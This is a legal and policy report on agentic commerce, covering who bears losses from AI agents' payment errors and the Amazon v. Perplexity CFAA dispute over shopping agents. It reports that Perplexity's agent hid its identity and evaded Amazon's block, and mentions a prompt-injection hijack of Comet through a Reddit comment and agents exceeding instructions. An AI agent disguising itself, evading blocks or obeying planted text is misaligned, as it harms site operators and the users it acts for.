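*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new written rules for agents' payments to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, the Visa Core Rules require identity verification under the Intelligent Commerce specifications and use of the payment token issued for the purpose. Visa's public text omits proprietary information and some security details. In April 2026, Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules did not mention agents, and the company governed their payments through Agent Pay and related programmes. Later editions may differ.

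Rules about how an agent must pay do not determine who bears a loss. Suresh reports in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that no liability shift for agents' payments exists yet. Suresh leads work on agents at Worldpay, a payment processor that advocates for merchants on this question. If an agent authenticates properly and pays with a correctly issued token, the existing token rules generally apply and the issuer carries the fraud risk. Those rules do not make clear who bears the loss when a customer complains that the agent misunderstood an instruction.

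FBT Gibbons expects banks to fit complaints about agents' purchases into the existing dispute categories, and neither it nor Suresh describes a dispute code made for agents. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* points out that the current codes were not designed for cases where a customer disputes a purchase that they authorised and the merchant fulfilled correctly. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it benefits from merchants' concern, but Suresh describes the same gap.

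American Express has gone further than its larger rivals. The Paypers reports that the company has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. Suresh notes that this protects the cardholder but does not settle what losses the merchant must bear.

The card networks are still adding to their systems. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing agent risk and were working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications behind card payments, including 3-D Secure, has set up a task force on agents.

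### The gap in Regulation E

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including by debit card, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. The official interpretation uses the example of a family member or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" unless they have already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

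An AI agent is not a family member, and the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. One could argue that the customer gave access to the agent provider, which is an organisation, so the exclusion applies. One could also argue that the agent is only a tool, like a browser, so the customer started the transfer and it was not unauthorised. The customer seems to bear the loss on either reading.

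FBT Gibbons reaches a similar conclusion using the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The purchase probably counts as authorised because the customer allowed the agent to shop. The firm attributes this to a definition that covers only authorised and unauthorised transfers, with no category for purchases that the customer permitted but the agent carried out badly.

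The customer has few counterarguments. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the customer would have to show that they received no benefit, which is difficult if a usable product arrived. It also suggests that the customer might argue they were fraudulently induced to hand over card details by a promise that the agent would not make absurd purchases. The official interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the means of access by fraud. But this argument seems to require deception by the provider, so an ordinary software error would probably not be enough.

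Customers who stop trusting an agent should therefore notify the bank as well as disconnect it from their account. The notice doesn't undo earlier purchases, but under the interpretation it ends the customer's liability for later ones by the person it covers.

Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* reports that in June 2026 the head of New York's financial regulator said the agency was working out how existing consumer protections should apply to agentic commerce.

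### Different rights for credit cards

Credit cards in the United States come under a separate rule, Regulation Z. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars. If someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing. But the official interpretation again makes cardholders liable when someone they authorised exceeds that authority.

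The main advantage of a credit card is that, unlike a debit card, it lets the cardholder use a complaint against the merchant as grounds for not paying the issuer. For example, if the merchant sold defective goods and refuses to make amends, the cardholder can withhold whatever they still owe on that purchase. The cardholder must first try to resolve the dispute with the merchant. The purchase must normally exceed 50 dollars and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place.

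The right covers only claims that the customer already has against the merchant. If a product page wrongly described a filter as suitable for the customer's refrigerator, the customer has a good claim whether a person or an agent read the page. If the page was accurate and the agent misread it, the customer needs another ground, such as contract law on mistaken orders.

These rules are legal minimums. The major card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, but this does not help a customer whose purchase counts as authorised.

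### The European position

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. The customer's bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. If a thief used a stolen card, the customer is liable for at most 50 euros, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, the customer is liable for nothing unless they acted fraudulently. A record that somebody used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer consented.

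The directive does not mention AI agents, so it is unclear whether a general instruction to an agent counts as consent to a particular payment. A bank might also argue that a customer who gave security codes to an agent was grossly negligent.

Suresh notes that strong customer authentication, which normally requires two independent kinds of proof, can prevent an agent from paying at all. Visa reports that every transaction in its European trial programme for agents used a payment passkey, which linked the payment to a verified customer and an explicit instruction. But dynamic linking ties the customer's approval only to the amount and the payee, so a customer who confirms a payment of 140 euros to a shop has authorised it even if the agent chose the wrong filter.

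Such a customer has a better remedy outside payment law. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and return the goods. They may have to pay for the return, and some purchases are exempt, such as travel bookings for specific dates.

### Payments without chargebacks

Some agents can pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a website answer a request with a demand for payment. The agent sends a signed stablecoin payment, which settles at once, and receives what it paid for. The protocol has no chargeback because there is no card issuer to reverse the payment.

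FBT Gibbons concludes that the customer also lacks the protection of Regulation E. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they generally do so at the request of a court or the police, not because an agent bought the wrong filter. The merchant can still choose to refund the customer. Stablecoins remove the merchant's risk of chargebacks, but the customer gives up rights that come with paying by card. An agent should therefore ask the customer before choosing the payment method.

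### The wrong filter for 140 dollars

Suppose a customer in the United States asks an agent to buy a water filter for a particular refrigerator and spend up to $150. The agent spends $140 on a filter for a different refrigerator model. The shop described the filter accurately and sends what the agent ordered. If the shop accepts returns, the customer can send it back, and nobody loses much. But suppose the customer has opened the package, the shop refuses to take the filter back, and the customer disputes the charge.

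With a signed mandate, who bears the loss depends on what the customer signed. If the customer was present and approved a cart containing this filter, the shop has strong evidence and the customer probably bears the loss. If the customer was away and had signed an open mandate for "a refrigerator filter, up to 150 dollars", the customer probably still bears the loss, because the purchase met those conditions.

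An open mandate that names the refrigerator model is more awkward for the shop because it shows that the agent exceeded its instructions. Under Regulation E, the customer may still be liable when an authorised agent does this, but the issuer could ask why the shop accepted an order that did not match the mandate. AP2 does not specify who pays in that case. The shop could have avoided the problem by using its right to make the customer confirm the order.

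If the agent used a stored card and there is no mandate, the shop can only show that somebody used a valid session and sent the filter to the customer's home. The shop probably still has the stronger legal case, because the customer did authorise the agent, but it may lose the chargeback. The issuer has no record of the 150-dollar limit or the refrigerator model, and the customer may report the purchase as fraud. Suresh compares such a dispute to a coin flip and says that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. If the shop did not use 3-D Secure, it would normally bear the loss from a fraud claim.

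The shop may do better to give in, even with a good case. If it refunds the 140 dollars before the complaint becomes a chargeback and lets the customer keep the filter, it loses 140 dollars. If the dispute costs the average of 128 dollars, winning leaves the shop 128 dollars worse off and losing leaves it 268 dollars worse off. With a probability w of winning, the expected cost of a dispute is

128 + 140 × (1 − w).

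This is less than 140 dollars only if w is greater than 128 / 140, or about 91%. The average probably overstates the cost of a simple dispute, which would lower that threshold. A shop that always refunds would also attract customers who falsely blame an agent. Still, the calculation shows why small mistakes by agents will often cost merchants money even when they did nothing wrong. Visa is piloting a service that helps merchants settle complaints before they turn into chargebacks.

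The customer has a much stronger claim if a thief controlled the account and had the filter sent elsewhere, because the thief had no authority and the customer received no benefit. For a debit card, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the customer's loss to 50 dollars if they notify the bank within two business days of learning that somebody stole the card or other means of access. The limit rises to 500 dollars if they wait longer, though the extra amount covers only later transfers that an earlier notice would have prevented. Customers can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that lists it.

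A bank may not charge a customer more than these amounts for being negligent, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. With a credit card, the customer would owe at most 50 dollars, and probably nothing.

The issuer can then pass the loss to the shop through a chargeback, unless it authenticated the payment through 3-D Secure. If the thief used a registered agent with a correctly issued token, the issuer would generally bear the loss.

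It is hard to prove that a thief made the purchase. An issuer investigating a credit card claim can compare the purchase with the customer's past spending and check where the shop delivered the goods. A claim of theft is more credible if the goods went to an unfamiliar address than if they went to the customer's home.

Neither US rule settles who pays if a planted instruction made the customer's own agent buy the filter for an attacker. The issuer could argue that an authorised agent exceeded its authority, which leaves the customer liable. The customer could reply that the attacker started the payment by fraud. This reply is stronger for a credit card, because the official interpretation of Regulation Z covers anyone who starts a transaction through fraud, even without obtaining the card. The issuer could still argue that the agent, not the attacker, started the payment. The customer's reply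 is weaker under Regulation E, because its interpretation mentions only a person who obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery, and here the attacker only manipulated the software that had it.

The agent provider may be most at fault, but it is not normally a party to the card payment, so the loss cannot be charged back to it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that in November a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Card rules do not currently require this, so a customer, shop or bank that wants the provider to pay needs a contract with it or a claim under general law.

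## May a site refuse agents that its customers have chosen?

In the United States, a site may usually refuse agents that its customers have chosen. It can block any agent it recognises, ban agents in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who ignore the ban. It probably cannot use hacking law against the agent's maker, at least when the agent works in the customer's own browser. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. The ruling does not settle whether the same applies to agents that run in the cloud, and Amazon can still try other legal claims.

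### What a site has to prove under the CFAA

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company that suffers enough loss can sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary, the company must prove that the defendant:

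1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it was allowed,
3. obtained information as a result,
4. obtained it from a "protected computer", and
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The fourth point is easy to prove, because the term covers any computer used in interstate commerce and so practically every commercial web server. California's similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, also applies to someone who causes another person's computer to be accessed.

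Most earlier disputes were about authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power, a rival social network, used people's Facebook accounts with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so a person who may enter does not break the law by entering for a bad reason. The court left open whether only technical barriers can limit authorised access, or whether contracts and policies can too.

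*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned software that collected public profiles. The Ninth Circuit thought this was probably not access "without authorisation", because anyone could view the pages without logging in. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that the trial court found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping.

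A logged-in agent falls between these cases. The gate is up for the customer, but the site has objected to the customer's helper.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, shopped there anyway. It did not identify itself in the user-agent header, so Amazon could not use the header to recognise and block it. Amazon found another way to block it, but Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, according to Schwarz in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

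Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and the California law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would keep the Assistant out until the court decided the case, and Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures*. On that reasoning, the customers' permission did not help Perplexity once Amazon had refused permission.

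The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 17 March, the day it was due to start. On 4 August, a three-judge panel cancelled it. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to take the case was 90 days later, on 9 December.

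The suit continues. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

### Why the court held that the customer "accessed" Amazon

The decision depended on how data moves when somebody shops with Comet. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's account:

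1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's request.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the customer's browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, and argued that nobody would say the browser company had entered the shop's computers. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct what the Assistant does in password-protected parts of the store.

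The panel agreed with Perplexity. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system and held that the customer does this with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel on the Assistant: "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

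The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers illegally, customers who helped it might also have committed a crime. The judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who accessed Amazon's computers, because "whoever" includes companies, and a company can break into a computer with a tool. The court still had to decide whose tool the Assistant was, and it did so mainly by tracing which machine contacted Amazon. This test is clear, but it gives little weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers chose each click. The reasoning is most open to challenge under the California law, which covers causing access as well as gaining it, though the panel held that the customer was responsible under that law too.

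It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm, for which customers would blame the agent they had chosen. They found the evidence of security risks limited. Published research could strengthen Amazon's argument about security, since Brave's researchers hijacked the Comet browser with a Reddit comment in 2025, but it would not change who "accessed" Amazon.

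### What follows for cloud agents

Suppose the customer who wants Sunday's flight uses a cloud agent, and the airline has told the agent's provider not to access its site. The provider's servers send every request to the airline, so the provider cannot rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most.

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) points out that the panel expressly left open whether a provider's control over an agent could amount to entering a site's servers. If a court decided that it does, *Power Ventures* would become relevant again, because the panel distinguished that case without overruling it. The airline could then argue that the customer's consent was not enough once the airline had objected. It would still have to prove its loss and the other elements of its claim.

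The provider could reasonably reply that the airline's customer is operating a browser that happens to be elsewhere. The *Cablevision* copyright case, which the law teacher Eric Goldman mentions in a comment below McCarthy's article, would support this reply. It concerned a video recorder that customers operated remotely, and the court held that customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, although the machines were not in their homes. The comparison is imperfect because pressing "record" determines exactly what the machine copies, whereas a customer who asks for a Sunday flight leaves each click to the provider's model.

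Until a court rules on a cloud agent, providers have a legal reason to prefer local ones. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. A shift to local agents could make things harder for site operators, who can recognise cloud agents more easily. Providers that are easier to identify may also face more legal risk for the same task.

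### Rulings elsewhere in the United States

Wilson Sonsini describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the CFAA. Courts in other regions do not have to follow its decisions.

The closest contrary ruling that Schwarz discusses is *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*. Ryanair accused Booking and related travel sites of taking data from a part of its website that required a login. Booking argued that only the party that directly enters a computer can be liable, but the court held that a company may also be liable if it directs, induces or controls another party's violation. A jury accepted this theory against Booking.com, but the court set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not met the $5,000 threshold. The companies settled in August 2025.

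Amazon could not simply apply the theory to Perplexity, because the theory requires someone else to have broken the law. If it is the customer who accesses Amazon, and the customer is entitled to, Perplexity has not induced a violation. The theory would be more useful against a provider whose agent helped customers regain access after the site had closed their accounts.

A 2025 decision by another appeals court, the Third Circuit, is in line with the Perplexity ruling. Wu notes that the court declined to treat breaches of an employer's computer policies as hacking, partly because the employer could bring other claims, such as breach of contract.

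### What a site can still do

The August ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to let the Assistant in. A site that wants to keep agents out has several options.

| Option | Aimed at | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical block | The agent | Local agents are hard to recognise |
| Closing accounts under the terms of service | The customer | The site loses a paying customer |
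| Claim for breach of contract | Usually the customer | A provider is bound only if it accepted the terms |
| Claim that the provider interfered with customers' contracts | The provider | The panel did not address it |
| Claim for trespass to the site's servers | The provider | The site generally has to show damage or a real burden |
| Claim for bypassing technical protection | The provider | The relevant law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects copyright |

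A site's most direct option is to block the agent. Wu quotes a description of how Amazon's engineers analysed network traffic and browser data to build a fingerprint for Comet. This is some evidence that a large company can recognise a particular local agent on a live site, at least until the agent's next update.

It is less clear whether a provider breaks the law by evading a block. Wu argues that Amazon's block was not a gate in the *Van Buren* sense, because the customer's password still worked and Amazon had objected only to the customer's software. A court could disagree, since *Van Buren* did not define every kind of gate and a block on particular software is a technical barrier.

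The panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Schwarz, Amazon's terms on agents are addressed to the customers who use them, not to companies such as Perplexity. Amazon at first suspended some of those customers' accounts but then reversed course. Wu found no evidence in the court record that Amazon had closed an account because somebody used the Assistant. Punishing customers could lose a shop sales, which gives it a reason to sue the agent's maker instead.

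The wording of a ban can also matter. Schwarz argues that Amazon's warning letter, unlike Facebook's letter to Power, did not withdraw access altogether. Amazon told Perplexity to stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents. On this reading, Perplexity broke a condition of use, which is a matter for contract law. A site that wants to exclude an agent completely should therefore say so plainly, and one that only wants agents to identify themselves should state that condition in its terms.

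Trespass claims depend on how the activity affects the site's servers. Pattison and colleagues describe two older cases. In 2000, a court stopped an auction aggregator from crawling eBay, where its crawler generated about 1.5% of daily traffic. In 2003, California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers.

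Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. At Microsoft Clarity's November ratio of one agent session to 1,100 human ones, agents would then add about 1.8% (20 / 1,100) to the load from people. That is close to the share in the eBay case, but the figure of 20 is anecdotal, and the load would come from several providers. A trespass claim against a single provider's shopping agent would therefore probably be weak.

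A software maker can lose in court even when its customers operate the software. Goldman recalls a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software to buy scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. Courts may therefore look closely at how much a provider keeps helping after it hands over the software.

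### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law gives customers more rights over their data but, apart from open banking, no general right to send an agent into an account. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists four EU laws on accessing data, moving it or connecting services: the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the Data Act. The paper points out that a platform can comply with rules on moving data and still ban automated use of accounts.

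The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give customers, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the customers' own data. An agent could use this right to obtain a list of past orders from such a platform, but not to place a new one.

In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Ryanair and PR Aviation, a price-comparison business, that EU database law does not prevent a site from restricting by contract the use of a database which that law does not protect. A customer who agrees to an airline's terms might therefore be bound by a ban on agents, subject to national contract law and consumer protection.

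EU countries must also make it a crime to enter a computer system without right by infringing a security measure. A valid login by a willing customer makes the offence harder to establish, but national laws differ in their details.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is worded more broadly than the CFAA. It covers anyone who causes a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Perplexity's instructions cause customers' browsers to request pages. A British court might therefore not find it decisive that Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's.

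The court would also have to decide whose permission counts, because the Act's test is whether somebody entitled to control the access has consented. For a shop's server, the consent needed is probably the shop's, although a customer arguably controls access to their own account. The Act creates criminal offences and does not itself give the shop a right to sue, so contract law would probably matter more in an ordinary commercial dispute.

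### The argument for letting sites decide

According to a summary by Forkast, Amazon argues that permission to use an account is personal to the account holder, who cannot pass it to another company's software. *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that, in the appeal, Amazon called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of the law. Trade bodies for retailers, publishers and airlines also submitted briefs in the case.

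The practical argument is security. Amazon has to deal with the consequences when an agent buys the wrong product or is hijacked, and it cannot prepare if agents pass for people. Zhang and Xu add that automated use can weaken the signals that reveal fraud, increase the load on servers and expose other people's data. The last risk is greater on a messaging service than in a shop, because the customer's account contains messages from other people.

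These are good reasons for agents to identify themselves, but weaker reasons for sites to exclude every agent that does. Perplexity's difficulty was that identifying the Assistant would have made it easy to block. A duty to identify seems fair only if sites accept some limit on blocking, and such a limit is workable only if agents identify themselves.

### The argument for letting customers decide

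The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Perplexity, with Mozilla and three other organisations. After the ruling, EFF repeated its main argument, that the customer operates the tool and Perplexity does not access Amazon. The argument is persuasive for a local agent, but it does not settle the question for a cloud agent.

Forkast reports that *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, warned that a broad reading of the CFAA could discourage digital journalism and research. The concern extends beyond shopping because reporters and researchers also use software to study websites whose owners would prefer they didn't.

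In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2016) proposes that when a site requires a login, access is authorised only for the account holder or that person's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. This test does not depend on where the agent runs. Kerr applies it to the Amazon case in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, published in Reason. When Kerr gave an assistant the password to an email account and asked the assistant to get students' assignments from it, the assistant had the same right to enter as Kerr. Someone who bought a customer's password from an employee to make money had no such right, even though the password worked.

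On this test, the Assistant is authorised while it does the customer's shopping, whichever server it runs on. Kerr also asks whether a shop's login is a gate, since many shops use accounts mainly to keep track of customers. Amazon's accounts contain addresses and payment details, so Kerr's doubt seems stronger for Amazon's public product pages than for its checkout.

Wu turns Kerr's idea into a rule for courts. The provider would inherit the customer's authorisation unless the site showed that the provider had used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for a separate product. The site never receives the customer's instruction, but Wu expects it to find evidence in its own logs and in documents that the provider must hand over during a lawsuit. That might work after an incident, but it would not help an airline decide within a second whether to accept a request.

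Hijacked agents are hard to classify under both versions. An agent that follows planted text is not carrying out the customer's task, so it seems to lose its authorisation under Kerr's test. It isn't serving the provider either, so Wu's exception would not apply. The provider would probably not be liable under the CFAA in any case, because the law requires intentional access.

### Conditions on a right to delegate

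Two papers from the summer of 2026 argue that customers should have a conditional right to use agents even when a site objects.

Pattison and colleagues argue that a site should not restrict which agent a customer uses, just as it should not restrict which browser. One objection is that sites may forbid customers to lend accounts to friends, so they may forbid agents too. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account avoids paying for one, while an agent is not a potential customer. This reply works for a newspaper subscription but not for a shop that worries about hijacked agents, so their proposal also allows restrictions that address a concrete risk.

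Under their proposal, an agent would have to identify itself and the person who authorised it, and the site would have to disclose which agents it blocks and why. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent would need to show only that somebody had authorised it. Acceptable reasons for restricting agents include preventing fraud, limiting server load, protecting other people's privacy and keeping some spaces, such as support groups, for people. A site could not restrict agents to keep customers locked in or to protect itself from competitors.

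Zhang and Xu approach the question as economists. They compare three systems in a model with a user, an agent provider and a platform:

- If the platform decides, it can wait until users and providers have invested in making an agent work there, then threaten to exclude it. Because users and providers expect this, they invest less.
- If the user decides, that problem becomes smaller, but the provider has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and to other people.
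- Under "certified delegation", the platform must admit an agent that meets a published standard and may refuse any other.

In their simulations, providers invested less under platform control in all 14 versions of the model, and certification gave the best overall result in 13. The authors chose the model's values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from real markets, so the simulations show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how large the benefits would be.

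Certification would require the user's explicit and revocable permission, limits on the data the agent collects, reliable logs and compliance with the site's rate limits. The right would not cover defeating a CAPTCHA or any other security system. Zhang and Xu would apply stricter standards to payments than to product comparisons.

They consider three possible certifiers. A platform knows its own systems best but may want to exclude rivals. A government agency may be too slow. They think independent auditors under public supervision would best keep the platform's interests out of the technical judgement. Such auditors could also address the complaint that a private company like Cloudflare decides which agents other sites trust. But a small provider might find an audit expensive.

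The Assistant would not have met Pattison and colleagues' conditions while it presented itself as an ordinary browser. Winning the argument about the CFAA therefore does not by itself give an agent a protected right to access a site.

### Competition and accessibility

Perplexity says that Amazon's real aim is to protect its business by promoting its own AI tools and showing customers more adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product skips much of the content that earns Amazon money. Wu notes that Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

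This gives Amazon a commercial motive, but it does not refute the security argument, because one ban can serve both purposes. Security is a less convincing explanation if a site admits its own agent but refuses an equally safe rival.

US competition law would probably not force Amazon to admit the rival. Pattison and colleagues cite *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which the Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to help competitors. They see more promise in consumer protection law. A site that advertises full access while secretly blocking customers' agents might be deceiving those customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception. A site that announces its ban would avoid this claim.

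Pattison and colleagues also compare agents with screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, and with ad blockers. They argue that the law has long protected both, although both change how a user experiences a site. They do not present evidence on how many disabled people depend on AI agents. The argument would be strongest for a customer who cannot use a site without an agent, because a ban on agents would also exclude the customer. A site could address this by making its pages accessible or by allowing exceptions to the ban.

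A bill in the US Congress, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require the platforms it covers to admit authorised agents from other companies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The draft published in June applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. Agents would owe a duty of loyalty to their users and face limits on making money from users' data (summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). If the bill became law with the June draft's threshold, most online shops would remain free to refuse agents.

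## What does a site owe its users, and what falls on users and agent providers?

A site operator owes its users appropriate security whether or not it admits agents. Orders an agent places will usually bind the user who sent it, and the agent provider has its own duty to protect the data it handles. Very little law deals specifically with agents, so other responsibilities depend on contracts and on judgements about who could have prevented a loss.

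### Duties that exist whoever is visiting

In the European Union, the main duty comes from Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom has kept in its own version of the law. An organisation that handles personal data must ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the available technology, the cost, the purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. A pharmacy therefore needs stronger protection than a shop that sells tents.

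Article 32 of the GDPR covers both the organisation that decides how to use the data and any company that handles the data on its behalf. An agent provider that reads customers' emails or stores their session cookies is normally one or the other, so it has the same duty as the site. The customer does not have this duty, because the GDPR excludes purely personal activities.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission instead treats poor security as an unfair business practice, and a federal appeals court accepted this approach in 2015 in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company can therefore argue that careful customers would have avoided the harm. State attorneys general enforce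 similar state laws.

Operators also have to protect personal data that anyone can view, such as public profiles, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), which 16 regulators endorsed. Some of the scraping defences it lists would also work on agents inside accounts, because they depend on what an account does, not who operates it. For example, a social network can limit how many other people's profiles one account may open in an hour. The regulators accept that slow, careful scraping often looks like ordinary use.

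They do not consider a contract sufficient protection. An operator that allows others to collect personal data must have a lawful basis for doing so, and it should monitor whether those collectors keep to the agreed limits. An operator that admits agents to pages with other people's data should therefore not rely only on a provider's promise to obey privacy law.

### What regulators decided about 23andMe

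23andMe sells DNA tests and shows customers their results in an online account. From 29 April to 20 September 2023, an attacker tried to log in to these accounts with email addresses and passwords stolen from other sites, a method called credential stuffing. The attacker got into 18,222 accounts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), conducted with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

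Most of the harm came from a feature that showed customers their genetic relatives. Each account that used it displayed 1,500 or 5,000 other customers' profiles, depending on the subscription. The attacker used it to copy information about almost 7 million people, or about 380 for every account entered.

In a letter to lawyers for some of the victims of its data breach, 23andMe blamed users for "negligently" reusing passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *23andMe Blames User “Negligence” for Data Breach*. TechRadar's *23andMe blames users for security breach* quotes the company's conclusion that the incident did not result from any failure to maintain reasonable security.

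The 23andMe users whose accounts the attacker entered had probably reused passwords. But nearly all the victims were relatives whose own accounts were never entered, so their passwords made no difference. The company could also have expected the attack. The Arizona Attorney General (2024) wrote to 23andMe that the attacker had "predictably" used this method.

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) fined the company £2.31 million on 5 June 2025. The ICO had proposed £4.59 million in March, and it set the final amount after considering the company's objections and its failing finances. It found weaknesses at almost every stage:

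| Protection | What 23andMe had | What the ICO concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor at login | Optional, and 0.2% of customers used it | It should have been compulsory; the attacker entered none of the accounts that had it |
| Check for leaked passwords | A comparison with 20,000 of them | A free service would have covered more than 500 million |
| Warnings about reuse | On a help page and a blog | The company could not ensure that customers read them when choosing a password |
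| Device recognition | None | It could have partly made up for the lack of a second factor |
| Check before downloading raw genetic data | None | Such sensitive data needed an extra check |

23andMe said it had made the second factor optional because many of its customers were older and had limited digital skills. The ICO saw no evidence that the company had surveyed customers or run a trial before deciding this, and concluded that it had put convenience ahead of security. Requiring the second factor would have taken little work, because 23andMe had already built it.

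23andMe also missed several warnings. In July, the attacker logged in to one account more than a million times in a day and crashed the site. In August, someone wrote claiming that 10 million customers' data had been stolen, and the security team dismissed the message as a hoax. The company discovered the breach only in October, after the attacker advertised the data on Reddit.

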